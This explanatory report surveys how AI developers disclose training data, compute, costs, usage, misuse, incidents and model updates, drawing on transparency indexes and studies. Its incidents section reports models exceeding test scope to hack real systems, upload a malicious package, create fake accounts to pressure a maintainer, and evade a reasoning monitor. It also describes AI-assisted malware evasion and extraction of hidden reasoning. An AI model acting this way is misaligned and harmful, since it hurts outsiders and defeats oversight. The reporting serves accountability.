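Nine companies earned the point for naming whose computers they used. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI earned no other points on computing, and all four had used their own computers, so readers learned very little. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. IBM and Writer disclosed energy, carbon and water figures, and Meta disclosed only carbon.

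Some of the zeros partly reflect how Wan and colleagues collected the information. Mistral earned 15 upstream points in 2024, when it answered their questionnaire about an open model. It earned none in 2025, when it did not answer and the researchers examined a closed model instead. But Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in 2025, so they could easily have added facts about data and computing, and they mostly chose not to.

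### What two published costs reveal

Writer put the cost of its model at around $7–8 million, compared with IBM's $10 million for Granite 3 8B. Writer spent about $6 million on computing and about $1.5 million on research and development. Wan and colleagues interpret IBM's breakdown as 40% for data, 40% for experiments and 20% for the final training run, and Writer's as nothing for data, 20% for experiments and 80% for the final run.

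Outsiders often start estimating the cost of a secret model from the computing in its final training run. That computing would account for only $2 million of the $10 million cost of IBM's model, but most of the cost of Writer's. No single multiplier would correct both estimates, so readers can't work out what a model cost from a published figure for the final run alone.

Part of the difference may come from how the companies count costs. Writer's breakdown has no line for data, and its computing figure may cover more than the final run. Neither company lists staff costs separately. The figures give customers and investors a rough idea of how much revenue a model like these must earn to cover its cost, but they aren't enough to make the same estimate for a leading model.

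### The reasons companies give

For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary and that it withheld it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged on 33 indicators that it did not publish the information. Google did so on 30 and sometimes gave a more specific reason:

- Attackers could use details of the training data to poison it.
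- Figures on computing and architecture could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer the model.
- The industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impacts.
- The total cost of a model is highly confidential business information.

The trade-secret argument is plausible for the largest models. IBM and Writer show that a company can publish its computing and costs, and Writer is the stronger example because it is a start-up that depends on selling AI and keeps its weights closed. But the most advanced developers probably have little to learn from either company's disclosures. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed a training computation of 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1/170 of California's threshold for a frontier model. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers disclose least about computing for the models with the highest estimated computing. This fits the economic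 theory that companies stay silent when disclosure would harm them too much, if that harm grows with a model's strength.

This argument applies less well to DeepSeek. Its R1 model competed with leading American models in early 2025, yet DeepSeek disclosed how long the final training run took, which hardware it used, who owned that hardware and how the company divided computing among its teams. It disclosed much less about its data. DeepSeek had less to protect than Google, because anyone could already download the model and study its architecture. Its training was also unusually cheap for the industry, so the figures were good publicity.

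Google said it withheld its computing total because the total, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. This is a reason to keep at least one of those facts secret, but Google earned no points for the model's basic properties or for the properties of its data. It could have published the total and withheld the rest, although competitors may be able to estimate some of the missing facts.

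The risk of poisoning is a better reason to withhold some details about training data than others. Somebody who knows which websites a developer collects text from could plant harmful material there before the next collection. This is a reason not to name obscure sites, but attackers can already guess the most popular ones. It is a weak reason to withhold the size of the data or its mix of languages, which give an attacker no target. IBM named its main sources despite this risk, and the makers of fully open models publish enough for others to rebuild the dataset.

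Google has a point about environmental measurement. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases based on the local electricity grids, and zero tonnes after counting the company's clean-energy purchases. Wan and colleagues compare the larger figure to the emissions from a year's electricity use in 268 American homes. A company can still publish both figures and explain the difference, as Meta did, or publish a range, as AI21 Labs did in 2024 when it reported between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a model. A range that wide isn't very informative, but it shows how uncertain the company is. By 2025 AI21 Labs had stopped giving a figure and instead referred to its computing providers' sustainability programmes.

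Some companies publish the environmental impact of an average chatbot exchange. That figure excludes training, and nobody can calculate the overall impact from it without the total number of exchanges.

IBM (2025) gives a commercial reason for its openness. In its announcement of the index result, it argues that businesses need to know how developers build and govern models so that they can trust the results, reduce their risks and defend decisions they make with AI. Openness is therefore part of what IBM sells, whereas Google uses secrecy to protect its products.

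### How copyright lawsuits punish disclosure

Google does not list lawsuits among its reasons, but Wan and colleagues think copyright cases discourage companies from describing their data. Blankvoort and colleagues similarly argue that developers used to reveal more but became secretive to avoid liability and gain an advantage over competitors.

Before suing, a copyright holder needs some reason to believe that a developer used a particular work. The model itself is poor evidence of this, and a published list of sources is much stronger. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a work without reproducing it for users. Models can also reproduce a passage word for word even if it never appeared in their training data, by joining fragments from elsewhere.

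Disclosing training data can help plaintiffs sue, as happened to Meta. Its 2023 paper on the first Llama model named the sources of the training data, including Books3, a collection that contained pirated books. When Richard Kadrey and other authors sued the company that July, their complaint cited the paper. In June 2025 a judge ruled for Meta on the use of the books for training, because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. A separate claim, that Meta distributed pirated files while downloading them, remained.

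In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge ruled the same month that training on the authors' books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he ruled that the exception did not cover the library of pirated books that Anthropic had kept. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement was over how Anthropic had obtained the books, which the index's questions on acquisition are meant to reveal.

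These rulings came from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges. In January 2026 Shen and colleagues still described fair use for generative models as under debate. If higher courts accept that training is fair use, a developer that acquired its data legally will have less to fear from describing it, but one that used pirated copies might still have a strong reason to stay silent.

Secrecy about training data protects a developer mostly by preventing a lawsuit, or by keeping other copyright holders from joining one. Shen and colleagues mention an American court that allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use. Plaintiffs who get that access may learn far more than any public summary would have told them.

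The penalties for not disclosing are also small by comparison. Shen and colleagues expect California to enforce its training-data law, AB 2013, through a general unfair competition statute, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. It would take 600,000 violations at the maximum fine to equal the *Bartz* settlement. Private plaintiffs can't collect those fines, and they must show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, not because it used their work. A developer may therefore rationally decide to break the disclosure law. Doing so is less attractive in the EU, where the maximum fines are much higher.

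The risk of lawsuits can't explain all the secrecy, though. Shen and colleagues argue that an author needs to be able to check whether a particular work is in the training data, and that general descriptions are too vague for this. Publishing a general description should therefore add little to a developer's legal risk. Knowing a dataset's size or the energy used in training would not help most plaintiffs either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic withheld both.

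The threat of lawsuits also affects companies that nobody has sued. Meta earned four of the 12 points on acquisition and Anthropic earned three, though both were defendants in major cases brought by authors. Mistral and xAI, which weren't among the main defendants at the time, earned none. They may have wanted to avoid becoming the next defendants, but there is no sign in these scores that a company's own lawsuits determine how much it reveals.

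### Which facts disappear first

Islam and Zaman's October 2026 audit of 41 releases helps distinguish fear of competitors from fear of lawsuits as reasons for not disclosing. Scores for pretraining information fell more often than they rose. Altogether, later releases lost 38 points and gained 28.

Competitors would want to know how a developer cleaned and filtered its data, and copyright holders would want to know where the data came from. Meta's paper on the first Llama named the sources and gave each one's share of the training mix. The Llama 2 paper described its sources only broadly and lost all three points for data processing. With Llama 3.1, Meta again earned all three points for processing but did not provide a similar list of sources. Its score for data acquisition fell from two to one to zero across the three papers.

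This is what one would expect from a company that worried more about plaintiffs than competitors. But it is only one family of models, and fear of competitors could explain the Llama 2 paper equally well. Islam and Zaman also evaluated the documents available in 2026 and counted an older description only if the developer had explicitly said it still applied, so a lost point may mean only that the developer did not repeat something that hadn't changed.

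The same split appears among the 27 releases whose developers published the weights but not the full training materials. Developers gave the size of the training data for 23 of these releases, but described how they had acquired it for only five and met the requirement to name the largest public datasets for only one. The size is safe to publish because it gives plaintiffs no grounds to sue and is of little use to competitors trying to copy the model.

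The other 14 releases, whose developers also shared most of their training code and data, averaged 16.1 points, compared with 5.2 for the open-weight group. Much of this gap comes from how the groups were defined, because sharing code and data put a release in the open group and also earned it points. The highest score, 18, went to a model from Cerebras, which makes AI chips. A detailed training recipe advertises Cerebras's hardware, which gives it a reason to publish that companies selling access to models don't have.

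Secrecy can't be the main reason for every gap. None of the 14 open releases met the requirement on the mix of languages in the data, and only three met the requirement on subject areas. Their developers had little to hide, since others could obtain or reconstruct most of the data. They probably hadn't calculated the figures or didn't think readers would want them. Developers also sometimes published partial information, such as hours of chip time, without enough detail to earn the point.

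Dalerci and colleagues found similar gaps in the documentation of the 39 models in their German benchmark. Only seven came with a full account of how the developer selected its data. About half had no documentation of measures against unsuitable training data. A short statement that a company filtered out illegal material would hardly help a competitor or a plaintiff, so concerns about trade secrets or lawsuits don't explain this omission well.

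### Pay, pollution and consent

Some facts about how a model was built have little commercial value but could embarrass the company. Shen and colleagues cite reporting that Kenyan workers who labelled data for large AI companies did traumatic, insecure work. A buyer can't tell from the model how its developer treated such workers.

Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, looked for this kind of information in the documentation for 26 code-writing models from 10 publishers. They covered 20 topics, including consent, licensing, pay, working conditions and emissions. For each topic, a language model answered five questions about every document, from whether it mentioned the topic to whether it contained something a reader could check, and the answers produced a score from 0 to 5. In a test sample weighted to represent the full set, the score matched a person's exactly 76% of the time.

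The model cards averaged 1.77, and none mentioned fair wages. When Xu and colleagues followed the links from the cards to papers, dataset pages and other documents, the average rose to 2.82, but pay and working conditions were still poorly covered. The best account of pay by any publisher was in the paper on StarCoder, a model from the BigCode research collaboration. It reported an hourly rate of $7.30, chosen with different countries' minimum wages in mind.

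Emissions figures were also easier to find in papers than in cards. Hugging Face provides a standard field for emissions, but all 26 cards omitted that field. Several papers gave figures, though readers could not safely use all of them. The card for Code Llama 34B reports 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training nine models, while the paper, which Meta later updated, reports 228.55 tonnes for 12. The StarCoder2 paper estimates emissions for the two smaller models but not for the largest, whose card refers readers to the same paper. Google's complaint about missing standards is fairer than it first appears, but such inconsistencies are a reason to agree on a method rather than publish nothing.

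Scores differed much more between model families than within them. On the model cards alone, models in the same family differed by at most 0.65 points, while family averages ranged from 0.87 for OpenAI's gpt-oss to 2.58 for BigCode. Whether a model was specifically for writing code made little difference to its score. Each family in the sample came from a single publisher, so the results are consistent with disclosure depending on the organisation.

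Some of the similarity within families probably comes from reused text, because scores changed most when a publisher had rewritten the card. The number of releases between two models mattered much less.

The ranking also depends on which documents a reader counts. IBM's Granite family came sixth on model cards alone but first after Xu and colleagues added the documents the cards link to. Part of the improvement came from information that another company had published, on an Nvidia dataset page that names the standards a labelling contractor uses to set pay but gives no amount.

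## What do developers reveal after a model is in use?

Companies that publish hundreds of pages when they launch a model may publish very little about it once it is in use. Wan and colleagues' 2025 index has 19 questions about this, on three topics. On average, companies earned 25% of the points for usage data, 29% for impact and 43% for monitoring. The table gives each company's points, converted from the published percentages.

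| Company | Usage data (5 points) | Impact (7 points) | Monitoring (7 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Writer | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Midjourney | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
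| Average | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The usage questions cover how much people use a model, what for and in which countries, and how long the company keeps their data. The impact questions cover the products built on the model, how many people use them each month, the largest business and government customers, and any assessment of the model's benefits.

The monitoring average is higher partly because most of its questions are about arrangements, such as rewards for finding flaws, legal protection for outside researchers and a way to send feedback. Only two of the seven are about whether the company discloses security incidents and misuse, so a company could earn 71% of the points without describing anything that had gone wrong.

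A lack of information can't explain the zero scores, because a company can earn points by admitting what it doesn't know, as IBM and Writer probably did. Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models, so they can't see how people use the copies they download, but they could have said so. xAI kept the weights of Grok 3 to itself, so it had fewer gaps in its knowledge.

### Usage studies

Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in openness about usage for its analysis of one million conversations and a separate study of the economic tasks people do with Claude. These studies help outsiders see what people want from the model, but they are less useful for judging the scale of any effect because Anthropic did not give detailed figures for total usage. If 1% of conversations concerned medical symptoms, for example, a reader would not know whether that meant thousands of people or millions.

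The studies also help Anthropic because it can use them to show businesses and policymakers how people already use Claude at work. Competitors probably learn less from the studies than they would from the total volume of use or a list of the largest customers.

OpenAI earned only one usage point, but it has been more open than Anthropic about its chatbot's effects on mental health, which the index doesn't cover. OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card on sensitive conversations. A company with a very large consumer audience has more reason to answer questions about distressed users, so this disclosure may reflect OpenAI's market more than a general preference for openness.

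Companies are also unclear about what happens to the conversations they collect. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not explain in their privacy policies whether they remove a user's data from training data when the user asks them to. OpenAI described its policy well enough to earn the point, but Anthropic did not because it left unclear how a deletion request affects models in training or planned.

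### Reports on misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report that includes the surveillance system in Mali, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers cyber and influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, in which a developer secretly collects another model's answers to train its own.

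The cases are detailed. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products couldn't detect it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. For some operations, Anthropic also lists the web domains and network addresses involved, so defenders can search their own records for them.

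Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel misuse cases, which aren't typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is, whether it is growing or how much of it the company misses. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that how well they orchestrate AI now does. This sample is broader than a handful of case studies, but it still includes only accounts that Anthropic caught.

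Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use and hopes the report will help other developers recognise similar activity. The report also serves Anthropic's interests. Each case ends with the company disrupting the operation, and only one, an instance of distillation, involves its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This supports its claim that the extra safeguards on those models work.

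In the section on distillation, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Those companies' customers would want to know this, and Anthropic would benefit if they lost trust in its rivals. But Anthropic also reveals its own weaknesses. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and admits that another laboratory found ways to extract Claude's hidden reasoning.

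OpenAI and Google have similar reasons to publish because they, like Anthropic, sell access to closed models that competitors want to copy. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of distillation attacks in 2026. A developer whose users run its models on their own computers has no comparable records of misuse to publish.

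Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that occasional posts are different from formal reporting, in which companies use the same categories and methods on a predictable schedule. Anthropic's threat reports came out in March, August and November 2025, and then not until September 2026. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own recommendations for company disclosures, and Allison-Hope counts it as a client, so both have an interest in standardised reporting. Their criticism is still fair, because readers can't compare years or companies from a selection of striking cases.

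### Accounts of incidents

In summer 2026, AI models attacked real computer systems during several cybersecurity tests. The incidents did not involve ordinary customers, but later accounts of them revealed behaviour missing from the models' launch documents.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models compromised real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords. In one case, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, and Claude broke into the website.

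On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a similar problem in its own testing, where it had deliberately given models internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The models took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

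On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing both its own incidents and AISI's in depth, and it published the first analysis in September. It acknowledged that its original search of about 141,000 test transcripts had missed some, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

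Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package. Anthropic released the full transcript so that others could check its analysis.

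Some of the findings were unflattering. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as not real. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

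The second analysis, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out on 23 October. In nine of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When Anthropic replayed that run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time. Three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

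AISI (2026) published its own investigation of the same events on the same day. Both accounts found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could be because their training had improved or because they more often realised they were being tested. Someone who read only the company's account might not have learned that the question was open.

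Anthropic could hardly have kept these incidents secret. AISI had already published its case, and the company had to deal with the outsiders whose systems its models had attacked. The Record notes that the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic raised questions among policymakers about liability and disclosure standards, so silence would also have been risky. But none of this forced Anthropic to release a transcript, retract its earlier explanation or describe its monitor's failure. California's rules require developers to report serious incidents to the state, not to the public.

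Anthropic had something to gain from the detail. It could point out that the safeguards on its commercial products would have blocked the attacks, and it cited the incidents as a reason to slow frontier AI development, a policy it supports. The admission about the monitor is harder to explain as marketing, though it still had a commercial audience, since businesses that let Claude work unsupervised would want to know about it. Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing such findings, with criteria for what it reports and when. Keeping to that process when no outside body is about to publish would be better evidence that it discloses by choice than its response to a public incident.

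### Updates without an announcement

A customer may also want to know whether the model in use today is the one the developer tested. Developers can retrain a model, rewrite its hidden instructions, replace a safety filter or send some requests to a different version, all under the same product name. *Silent Updates*, an August 2026 study by Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a model's behaviour but is not publicly disclosed.

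The researchers scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety testing. Most questions were worth one point, and a few were worth more. The companies averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37.

| Company | Points | Share of applicable points | Publishes safety figures | Names the fixed version it tested |
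|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 22 | 63% | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54% | Yes | Partly |
| Google | 18 | 49% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 15 | 41% | Yes | No |
| Mistral | 15 | 41% | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 41% | No | No |
| AI21 Labs | 12 | 34% | Yes | No |
| Meta | 8 | 22% | Yes | No |

OpenAI earned more points than Cohere, which one passage of the paper calls the highest scorer. Cohere leads only as a percentage of the points available to it, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

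One researcher scored the companies, and the other checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody scored the companies a second time independently, so small gaps such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic mean little. Meta's low score may also partly reflect restricted access to its service during the study. Findings that no company met a given requirement are more reliable, because the researchers specifically searched for counterexamples.

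One of those findings is that an outsider can't connect a model's answer to the safety test that supposedly covers it. Seven companies publish safety figures, but only Anthropic names a fixed version that it tested and that customers can request. Even Anthropic earned only partial credit, because some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, some without safeguards.

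Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to illustrate the problem. OpenAI published a 40-page system card for it, with safety scores for several variants. Suppose that an auditor wants to check one of those scores:

1. The auditor looks up which model OpenAI tested. The card names "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", which are labels for product lines and can cover different versions over time.
2. The auditor then requests a model through OpenAI's programming interface, which offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which of these OpenAI tested.
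3. The auditor looks for the usage policy that applied to the tested version, but OpenAI's policies cover the whole service and aren't linked to particular versions.
4. The auditor considers running the tests again, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its service to benchmark competing systems.

If the auditor's results differ from those in the card, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the card was wrong or the model had changed. A dated model name wouldn't fully solve this, because the customer has only the company's word that the model behind the name, its instructions and its filters are the ones the company tested.

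Eight of the nine companies have a dedicated changelog, but most record new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, and two flag changes that affect safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the underlying model through ten documented releases over 19 months. It announced those releases, but software that requested the model by name would have received a different one without any change to its code. Consumers are told even less, since none of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclose which dated version it uses.

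Different sellers can also offer different versions of a service under the same name. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply by default. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud listed it until September.

Abraham and Bucknall think companies could fix much of this if they wanted to. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can confirm later that nothing has changed. This shows that the technique works, although a company that constantly adjusts its filters and instructions would have to track more than a model's weights.

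All nine companies score zero on matching answers to tests, which differences in their priorities can't explain. Companies as different as Cohere, DeepSeek and Google presumably share some reason not to offer it. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist stricter rules because the rules would increase costs, expose them to audits and limit their freedom to make changes quietly. Weak demand may be another reason, since a customer who only wants a working product may never try to reproduce a safety score.

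Six of the nine companies also have terms that could discourage outsiders from testing their models. Cohere, which does well on the scorecard, explicitly forbids benchmarking. The other five have restrictions on using their services to develop or support competing products, which could cover some testing. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports.

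Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would give developers less discretion over disclosure. A large change in a model's capabilities or refusals would require new safety tests, a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation, and any change to components such as filters or hidden instructions would require a public log entry. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

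### Models that developers use themselves

Some of the most consequential uses of a model are internal. Developers use their strongest models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by these privileged tasks, so their definition includes models that are also available to the public. A model that misbehaved in this role could sabotage safety research or plant flaws in later models.

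Companies already disclose some of their internal use of models. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models, and it has described how it watches internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Anthropic disclosed that employees used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour period of alignment testing. It also reported that the model made its staff four times as productive on average, a figure that is relevant to safety and also promotes the model.

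In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview with a section on how people were using the model (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later, the company corrected the report to clarify that its attack testing had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Few outsiders could have discovered that mistake, so the correction is some evidence that Anthropic cared about accuracy. It also shows how much readers depend on the company for such details.

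Charnock and colleagues propose 15 disclosures in four categories. The table gives examples.

| Category | What a developer would disclose | What it might prefer to keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research ability; the share of internal computing they use | Research strategy and unreleased models |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews | Valuable methods, or weak human oversight |
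| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; how it has tried to defeat its own monitors; results of alignment tests | Weaknesses that an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Poor internal procedures |

They single out four items as the most useful for the least burden: the behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond to them, any large differences in capability between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training process that human experts review. Developers would publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Reports would come every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, because a company can start using a model in a new way without releasing anything.

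The proposal allows for secrets, since a company can say that it uses a model to generate training data without revealing how. It does less to address the risk of embarrassment. If experts reviewed only a small share of the changes that AI made to a training process, even a one-line summary would attract attention from regulators and the press. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a duty to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely. For such cases they suggest confidential reviews, which would improve oversight without informing the public.

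Outsiders would also struggle to check the reports, because they can test a public model but not one that exists only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. The record would deter them only if someone could eventually learn the truth, which independent access makes more likely. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment to cover several companies.

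## Do customers, open weights, size or location explain who discloses most?

The developers that disclose most differ from the others in their customers, size and home country, and in whether they let people download their models. Any of these traits could explain a high score even if nobody at the company cares about openness. The table groups the 13 companies in the 2025 index by each trait and compares their average final scores. IBM's score of 95 skews every average that includes it, so the last column leaves IBM out.

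| Trait | Average with the trait | Average without it | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 68 (4 companies) | 29 (9) | 39 | 30 |
| Flagship model has open weights | 50 (5) | 35 (8) | 15 | 4 |
| Headquarters in the United States | 43 (9) | 35.5 (4) | 7.5 | 1 |
| Established company, not a start-up | 41 (6) | 40 (7) | 1 | −10 |
| Member of the Frontier Model Forum | 38 (5) | 42 (8) | −4 | 4 |

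Only the gap between business sellers and the rest stays large without IBM.

### Customers

Wan and colleagues sorted companies by how they sell their models. Companies with both a consumer app in Google's app store and their own programming interface count as serving both markets, those with only the interface count as business sellers, and those with only the app count as consumer companies. The business sellers (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, the seven companies that serve both markets averaged 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. The rule ignores revenue, so a company that earns most of its money from businesses still counts as serving both markets if it has an app.

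Business sellers' lead is widest upstream, where they earned about five times as many points as the others. Wan and colleagues think this is because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks. A bank whose chatbot gives biased answers has to deal with the complaints, so it has good reason to ask about data, tests and safeguards before it buys. IBM appeals to this worry when it advertises its Granite models by pointing out that other companies trained some of their models on pirated data.

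A survey of 400 people by Smith and colleagues gives this argument some support. They asked 94 people who build AI products which three kinds of information they would find most useful. For a simple low-stakes task, 56% chose at least one item about how a system is governed, such as training data, audits or documentation, compared with 77% when the task was to choose a model for a product. Of the builders, 73% knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 29% of ordinary users.

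However, ordinary users valued transparency in general about as much as builders did. They rated the importance of 13 features, from source citations to independent audits, at an average of 82 out of 100, against 84 for builders. Business customers may therefore differ from consumers mostly in knowing where to find information and how to use it. The survey doesn't show that builders would refuse to buy from a secretive developer.

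Developers can also answer a large business customer's questions privately, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish nothing. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to give companies that build on their models information that the public never sees. One company gave its focus on business customers as a reason for staying out of the index. If it had taken part and scored badly, the average for business sellers would have been below 68.

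Amazon is the main counterexample, because it sells its models mainly to businesses but scored 39. On the three largest upstream topics, it earned 3 of the 26 points, while IBM earned 26, Writer 18 and AI21 Labs 13. Google earned 5, and Amazon's results match Google's on 82 of the 100 indicators. Amazon's disclosures therefore look more like those of another large technology company than those of other business sellers.

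Another problem is that all four business sellers wrote their own reports for the index, which tends to raise scores, especially upstream. A fairer comparison is with the other three companies that did so, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which averaged 36. This reduces the gap from 39 points to 32, which is still large but is based on seven companies. Four companies picked at random from those seven would include all three top scorers about 11% of the time.

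Of those seven companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs do not. All four members scored lower than the three non-members, whereas the type of customer does not separate low scores from high ones perfectly. A company outside the Forum that sold to consumers and wrote its own report could help show whether membership or customer type matters, but the index has no such company.

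### Open weights

Developers that release their models' weights have less reason to keep the architecture secret, because anyone who downloads a model can inspect it. The five open-weight developers were the only companies in the index that described their architecture in detail. Releasing the weights also adds a point to a developer's score.

Without IBM, open developers still lead closed ones by 3.9 points on average, and these advantages account for nearly all of that gap. Five indicators cover basic information about the model and the release of its weights. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned four of those five points, while the closed developers averaged half a point, a difference of 3.5 points. Leaving out Writer and AI21 Labs as well brings both groups' averages to just under 30.

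Disclosure also varies greatly among open-weight developers. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 32. Downloading a model's weights doesn't show where the training data came from or how much computing power the developer used, so a company can release the weights without disclosing either.

Releasing the training code and data along with the weights makes a much bigger difference than releasing the weights alone. In Islam and Zaman's audit, the highest-scoring release with only open weights got 10 points out of 24 and the lowest-scoring fully open release got 14, although the audit awarded points for sharing code and data. IBM is the only company in the 2025 index that released code for training its model.

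Open-weight developers score much lower on sharing safety information. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank concerned with extreme risks from AI, graded nine companies on information sharing. Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, all known for open models, received between D+ and D−. The institute did not grade IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs.

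Mistral came last overall and, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, said that the ranking's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. This objection is reasonable for monitoring, since a developer can't watch how people use a model on their own computers, but Mistral could still publish the results of tests it ran before release. The grades may also partly reflect who answered the institute's survey. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer it, and all four received a D or D−.

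### Location

American companies scored an average of 43 and the other four companies 35.5, but without IBM the American average falls to 36.5. The two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, are American, and AI21 Labs, which came third, is Israeli.

The gap comes mainly from disclosures about usage, effects and accountability, where the researchers' method could have put foreign companies at a disadvantage. They searched mostly in English on Google, although a Chinese speaker on the team did extra searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions may be based on American or Western arrangements. For example, one is about how a company works with governments after release, and Chinese companies may do this in ways the question doesn't cover.

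Dalerci and colleagues found a similarly small difference in their German benchmark. American models averaged 28.4 points out of 42, while European and Chinese models both averaged 25.6, though the sample included only five Chinese models. The European models scored no higher than the Chinese ones even though the benchmark's questions come mostly from the EU's own documentation form. The AI Act applies to companies wherever they are based, so a European headquarters is a poor guide to legal pressure.

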